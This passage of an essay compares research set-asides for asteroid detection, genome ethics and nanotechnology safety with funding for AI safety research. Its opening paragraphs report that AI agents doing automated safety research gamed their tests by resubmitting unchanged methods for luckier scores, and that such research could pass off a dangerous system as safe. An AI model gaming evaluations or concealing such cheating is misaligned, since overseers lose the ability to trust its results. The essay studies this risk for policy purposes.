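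At these prices, the cost of one human hour buys about 37 agent hours, or a little over five doublings, excluding the cost of processors. The extra hours don't produce 37 times as many independent ideas. On flattery, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same published technique. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but warn that a future agent might try harder to hide its cheating. They also caution that their tests only roughly represent behaviour in real use, and that the methods may have damaged abilities the tests didn't measure.

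The harder problems in AI safety have no such tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also share those mistakes. If five independent studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a danger, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If all five share the same flaw, that chance is still 20 percent. Scientists in most fields would find such an error eventually, but in AI safety a company might release the system before they do.

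Automation also helps capabilities research, probably more than it helps safety research, because capabilities results are easier to measure. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. If they are right, safety's share of progress will shrink even if its share of computing stays fixed. Funding researchers who can turn a vague danger into a reliable test would then do more good than spending the same money on more agents.

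## What happened when funders reserved money for risk research

The United States has steered public money towards research on risks in three ways. Congress set a target for how many asteroids NASA should find. It made the Human Genome Project spend a fixed share of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. It let each agency decide how much to spend on nanotechnology safety and report the amount. Only the genome rule was a *set-aside*, a fixed part of a research budget reserved by rule for a stated purpose. Only the asteroid search dealt with an existential risk, so the other two cases can show how such arrangements work but not whether they help prevent extinction.

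### A target for finding asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. The few astronomers then looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth included Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker and Eleanor Helin, who used a small telescope at Palomar Observatory in California. *Improving the Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (Maryniak 1992) described the field as still consisting of "a small number of individuals" and teams.

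In 1990 Congress asked NASA how to speed up the search for asteroids. Astronomers at a NASA workshop responded with a plan, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992). They wanted six telescopes with mirrors two to three metres across, according to *An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe*. NASA expected the network to raise discoveries from a few a month to as many as a thousand a month, which would cut the time needed to list nearly all large asteroids from several centuries to about 25 years.

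Congress did not pay for the network. In July 1994, pieces of a comet that the Shoemakers and David Levy had discovered the year before hit Jupiter and left dark marks about the size of the Earth. Congress asked for another plan. Eugene Shoemaker led the group that wrote it, and their *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* for NASA included a suggested five-year budget. The comet got politicians' attention, and the astronomers could use that attention because they had already worked out what to ask for.

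In 1998 NASA committed to finding, within ten years, 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit, and one that large could cause a global disaster if it hit Earth. NASA had nearly met the target by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). By 2026 astronomers had found more than 880 of an estimated 934, or about 94 percent, according to a Bulgarian news article, *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди*.

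The asteroid search cost very little. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* puts spending in the early 2000s at $4 million a year, or about $40 million over the decade. The full cost was higher, because astronomers also used telescopes and detectors that the US Air Force had developed for tracking satellites. Even so, NASA paid for most of the search for the asteroids that most threaten human survival with a few hundredths of a percent of its budget.

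In 2005 Congress added the harder target of finding 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. There are about 25,000 of these objects. A 140-metre asteroid could destroy a city but not civilisation. It reflects only about a fiftieth as much light as a one-kilometre asteroid of the same material at the same distance, because reflected light is proportional to the square of the diameter. Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that Congress provided no money for the new target, so the search stalled for years.

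| Fiscal year | NASA's asteroid budget | Share of NASA's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.3 million | 0.02% |
| 2010 | $5.8 million | 0.03% |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | 0.11% |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | 0.23% |
| 2016 | $50 million | 0.26% |
| 2018 | $76 million | 0.37% |
| 2019 | $157 million | 0.73% |

Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, an advocacy group, argues that something else must explain the funding increases, because the case for searching for asteroids had not changed since 2005. The National Research Council's report helped. But the first two large increases coincided with plans to send astronauts to an asteroid, and NASA cited those plans when it asked for the money. Congress later started funding DART, the spacecraft that struck an asteroid in 2022, before NASA had formally proposed it, when the Maryland laboratory that managed DART had no other planetary mission to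 move on to. Dreier is inferring politicians' motives from the timing, but NASA's budget requests support the link between the first increases and the astronaut plans.

The extra money sped up the search. Astronomers had found 24 percent of the 140-metre objects by September 2014 and 45 percent by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). But much of the budget went to other projects, including DART, which received $98 million of the $157 million in 2019. The search programme's $41 million in 2025 was about what NASA had spent on asteroids in 2014, before adjusting for inflation.

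Finding the rest depends largely on NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. NASA expected to need $174.2 million for it in 2023, but the project got $90 million. Shortfalls like this raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the launch. The NASA Office of Inspector General traces some of these problems to NASA's science directorate, where asteroid defence competes with exploratory missions and some scientists consider practical work less valuable. In May 2025 the office in charge had one full-time civil servant overseeing it.

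Engineers were inspecting the NEO Surveyor telescope's sunshade in July 2026 (NASA, *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected*, 2026). The telescope's launch is planned for autumn 2027, according to a Czech news article (Vávra, *Vědci vydali děsivé varování. Smrtící asteroid Zemi jednou zasáhne, tvrdí NASA*, 2026). The telescope needs 10 to 12 years to complete its survey, so NASA would reach its 2020 target in the late 2030s.

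Setting a target works well for asteroid searches because astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed. If a new survey finds 100 large asteroids and 90 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 90 percent complete, though the true figure is lower if both the survey and the catalogue favour bright objects. Once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit well, they can usually predict its path for a century.

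NASA also acts on the findings. It has to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies if an object wider than 10 metres has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold for a possible impact in 2032, and NASA sent the notices. By the end of February, new observations had reduced the chance to almost zero.

Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Searching for asteroids carries little of that danger.

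### A fixed share for the ethics of genetics

The Human Genome Project aimed to read all of human DNA. Its first head at the NIH was James Watson, who had belonged to the phage group and signed the 1974 letter on genetic engineering. In October 1988 he announced that part of the project's budget would fund research on its effects on society. The project's planners knew that enthusiasm for genetics had once helped to justify forced sterilisation in America and mass murder in Nazi Germany.

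*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the programme, usually called ELSI, started with 3 percent of the NIH project's budget and reached 5 percent in 1991. Senator Al Gore pressed the Department of Energy, the project's other main American funder, to make a similar commitment, and it set aside 3 percent. In 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum at the NIH. The law makes an exception for years in which the director certifies to Congress that too few proposals on ethical issues are good enough (OpenJurist, *subpart 19*).

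ELSI's budget grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $18.9 million in 2016, and to $23.53 million in 2023 according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). It grew because the budget for genome research did. From 2018 to 2021 ELSI's share stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 percent, little more than the law required.

By September 1991 the NIH programme had paid for 25 research grants and ten conferences. Hoke's *Active and Recently Completed NIH ELSI Research Projects* lists an early grant for a study of how much couples want to know about their risk of having a child with cystic fibrosis. The programme later trained researchers and set up university centres. The set-aside founded a field. Dolan and colleagues say that the programme began with almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies to draw on, and that ELSI scholars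 have since produced thousands of articles and books.

It is less clear that ELSI changed genetics or policy. Dolan and colleagues give it some credit for the 2008 law against genetic discrimination, and for evidence behind the Supreme Court's ruling against Myriad Genetics, which had patented human genes. They also credit it with better consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data. But patient groups and politicians also wanted the discrimination law, and Congress took 13 years to pass one after the first bill in 1995. Dolan also works at a centre that ELSI funds. The best-supported claim is that ELSI changed how geneticists treat research participants. There is little sign that it changed their choice of research topics.

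In its early years, the programme could influence policy more directly through a working group of outside experts, which drew up proposals on insurance and privacy. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plans for an anthology on genetics and behaviour. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest and accused his institute of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins replied that the group was not a free-standing commission and needed some limits. An outside review then recommended dividing up the group's work, and the remaining members resigned. The advisers who followed mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities, while other government committees took over the policy work.

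Troy Duster, a sociologist who briefly replaced Andrews, thought it absurd to spend 95 percent on the science and 5 percent on studying its consequences. "What about 50:50?" he asked. A larger share would have paid for more research on the consequences, but it would not have settled the dispute with Collins, who would still have controlled the money.

Some genome scientists thought the programme wasted the project's money, while some bioethicists feared that people who lived on its grants would hesitate to criticise it. A House committee wanted a separate advisory commission because the programme mainly supported academic research. An assessment published by NHGRI, the genome institute at the NIH, found that the programme lacked the leadership to choose compelling priorities. Andrews reported that Watson said he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". He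 may have been joking, but others involved also thought he was willing to spend money on ethics for political reasons.

### A reporting category for nanotechnology

Materials a few billionths of a metre across can have useful new properties, and some may also be able to enter cells or pass from the blood into the brain. In 2005 the heads of the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense proposed spending about 10 percent of the government's nanotechnology budget on studying such risks. The next year Andrew Maynard and 13 other scientists set out a research programme in *Nature*. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI*, senators were "extremely concerned" that the risks were getting too little attention, and they asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to investigate.

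Congress had set no minimum for spending on nanotechnology risk research. The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinated 25 agencies but had no money of its own and could not tell them what to study. For 2006 the agencies reported spending $37.7 million on research into environmental, health and safety risks, about 3 percent of the $1.3 billion they spent on nanotechnology. By 2010 they reported $90 million, about 5 percent.

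GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) examined the 119 projects that five agencies had reported as risk research in 2006 and concluded that 22 of them, worth about $7 million, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many were attempts to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect dangerous chemicals. Without those 22 projects, risk research's share of funding falls from 3 percent to about 2.4 percent. Maynard, then at the Woodrow Wilson Center, counted only projects that were highly relevant to the risks and got about $13 million, or 1 percent.

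Agencies had no better category for the pollution projects and no guidance on how to divide a project between two categories, and the auditors did not accuse anyone of cheating. The total also left out some relevant work, such as NIH research on using tiny particles to deliver drugs, which would show how the particles behave in the body. But GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) describes much the same problem four years later. Of the 2010 projects that the auditors checked, 18 percent were not clearly about risk, and agencies still had no detailed guidance.

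If mislabelled projects took the same share of the money in both years, spending on genuine risk research still more than doubled. Relabelling inflated the total but probably does not explain the increase.

More than half of the reported money in 2006 came from the National Science Foundation, whose main purpose is to advance science. The Environmental Protection Agency, which would have to regulate many of the materials, provided a tenth. The agencies responsible for workplace rules, consumer products, and food and drugs had no research budgets.

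The work produced some practical results. In 2013, for example, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a nonbinding limit on carbon nanotubes in workplace air. But GAO found that the national strategy for this research had no performance targets or deadlines and no adequate estimate of what the research would cost. Nobody could therefore tell whether 5 percent was the right share.

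### Which of these conditions AI safety research meets

| | Asteroid search | Genome ethics | Nanotechnology safety | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined target | Yes, 90% of an estimated population | No, only a share of spending | No | Only for some faults in current models |
| Money controlled by people who want the result | Partly, within NASA's science budget | Partly, under the genome project's managers | Rarely | Yes at some funders, seldom inside companies |
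| Protection against relabelling | Strong for the search itself | Fairly strong, with separate grants | Weak | Weak |
| Route from findings to decisions | Yes, including the 1% rule | Indirect after 1997 | Mostly recommendations | Mostly the companies' own policies |

The target seems to have made the biggest difference, although three cases are too few to separate its effect from the fact that asteroids are easy to count. The target also helped after NASA missed the 2020 deadline, because it made the failure obvious. In 2022 Congress told NASA to give NEO Surveyor priority and report every year until the agency met the 90 percent target.

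AI safety researchers have tests for some faults, including the ten that AI agents worked on in the August 2026 study. But they can't list all the ways a future system might cause a disaster and then work through 90 percent of them. A government could set narrower targets, such as having independent testers check every large model for particular dangerous abilities before release. Such targets would show whether companies had done the tests, but not how much danger remained.

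Some AI safety money is controlled by organizations that want the research to succeed, such as Coefficient Giving and Britain's AI Security Institute, which decide how to spend their own budgets. Safety researchers inside companies usually depend on executives for computing power that the executives also need for products, as Leike's team did at OpenAI. These researchers are in much the same position as the ELSI working group under Collins.

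Relabelling would be a greater problem for AI than it was for nanotechnology, because so much AI research makes models both safer and more useful. For the invented company that spends $4 billion a year on research, a 5 percent set-aside would be $200 million. The company could comply without starting any new projects if work on misuse and on following instructions counts as safety, but if only preventing catastrophes counts, it would have to put another $160 million into that work.

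It would help if auditors used GAO's method of reading individual project descriptions and judging each project's main purpose. But companies would have to show outsiders their unpublished research, and the auditors would need a better definition of safety than the nanotechnology agencies had of risk.

Several AI companies have published policies on which test results would make them add safeguards or delay a release. They wrote these policies themselves and can change them. NASA also set its own 1 percent rule, but it doesn't lose sales when it announces that an asteroid might hit the Earth. An AI company that reports a dangerous ability may have to delay a product while its competitors release theirs, so it is safer for an outside tester to decide whether to report than for the company to decide.
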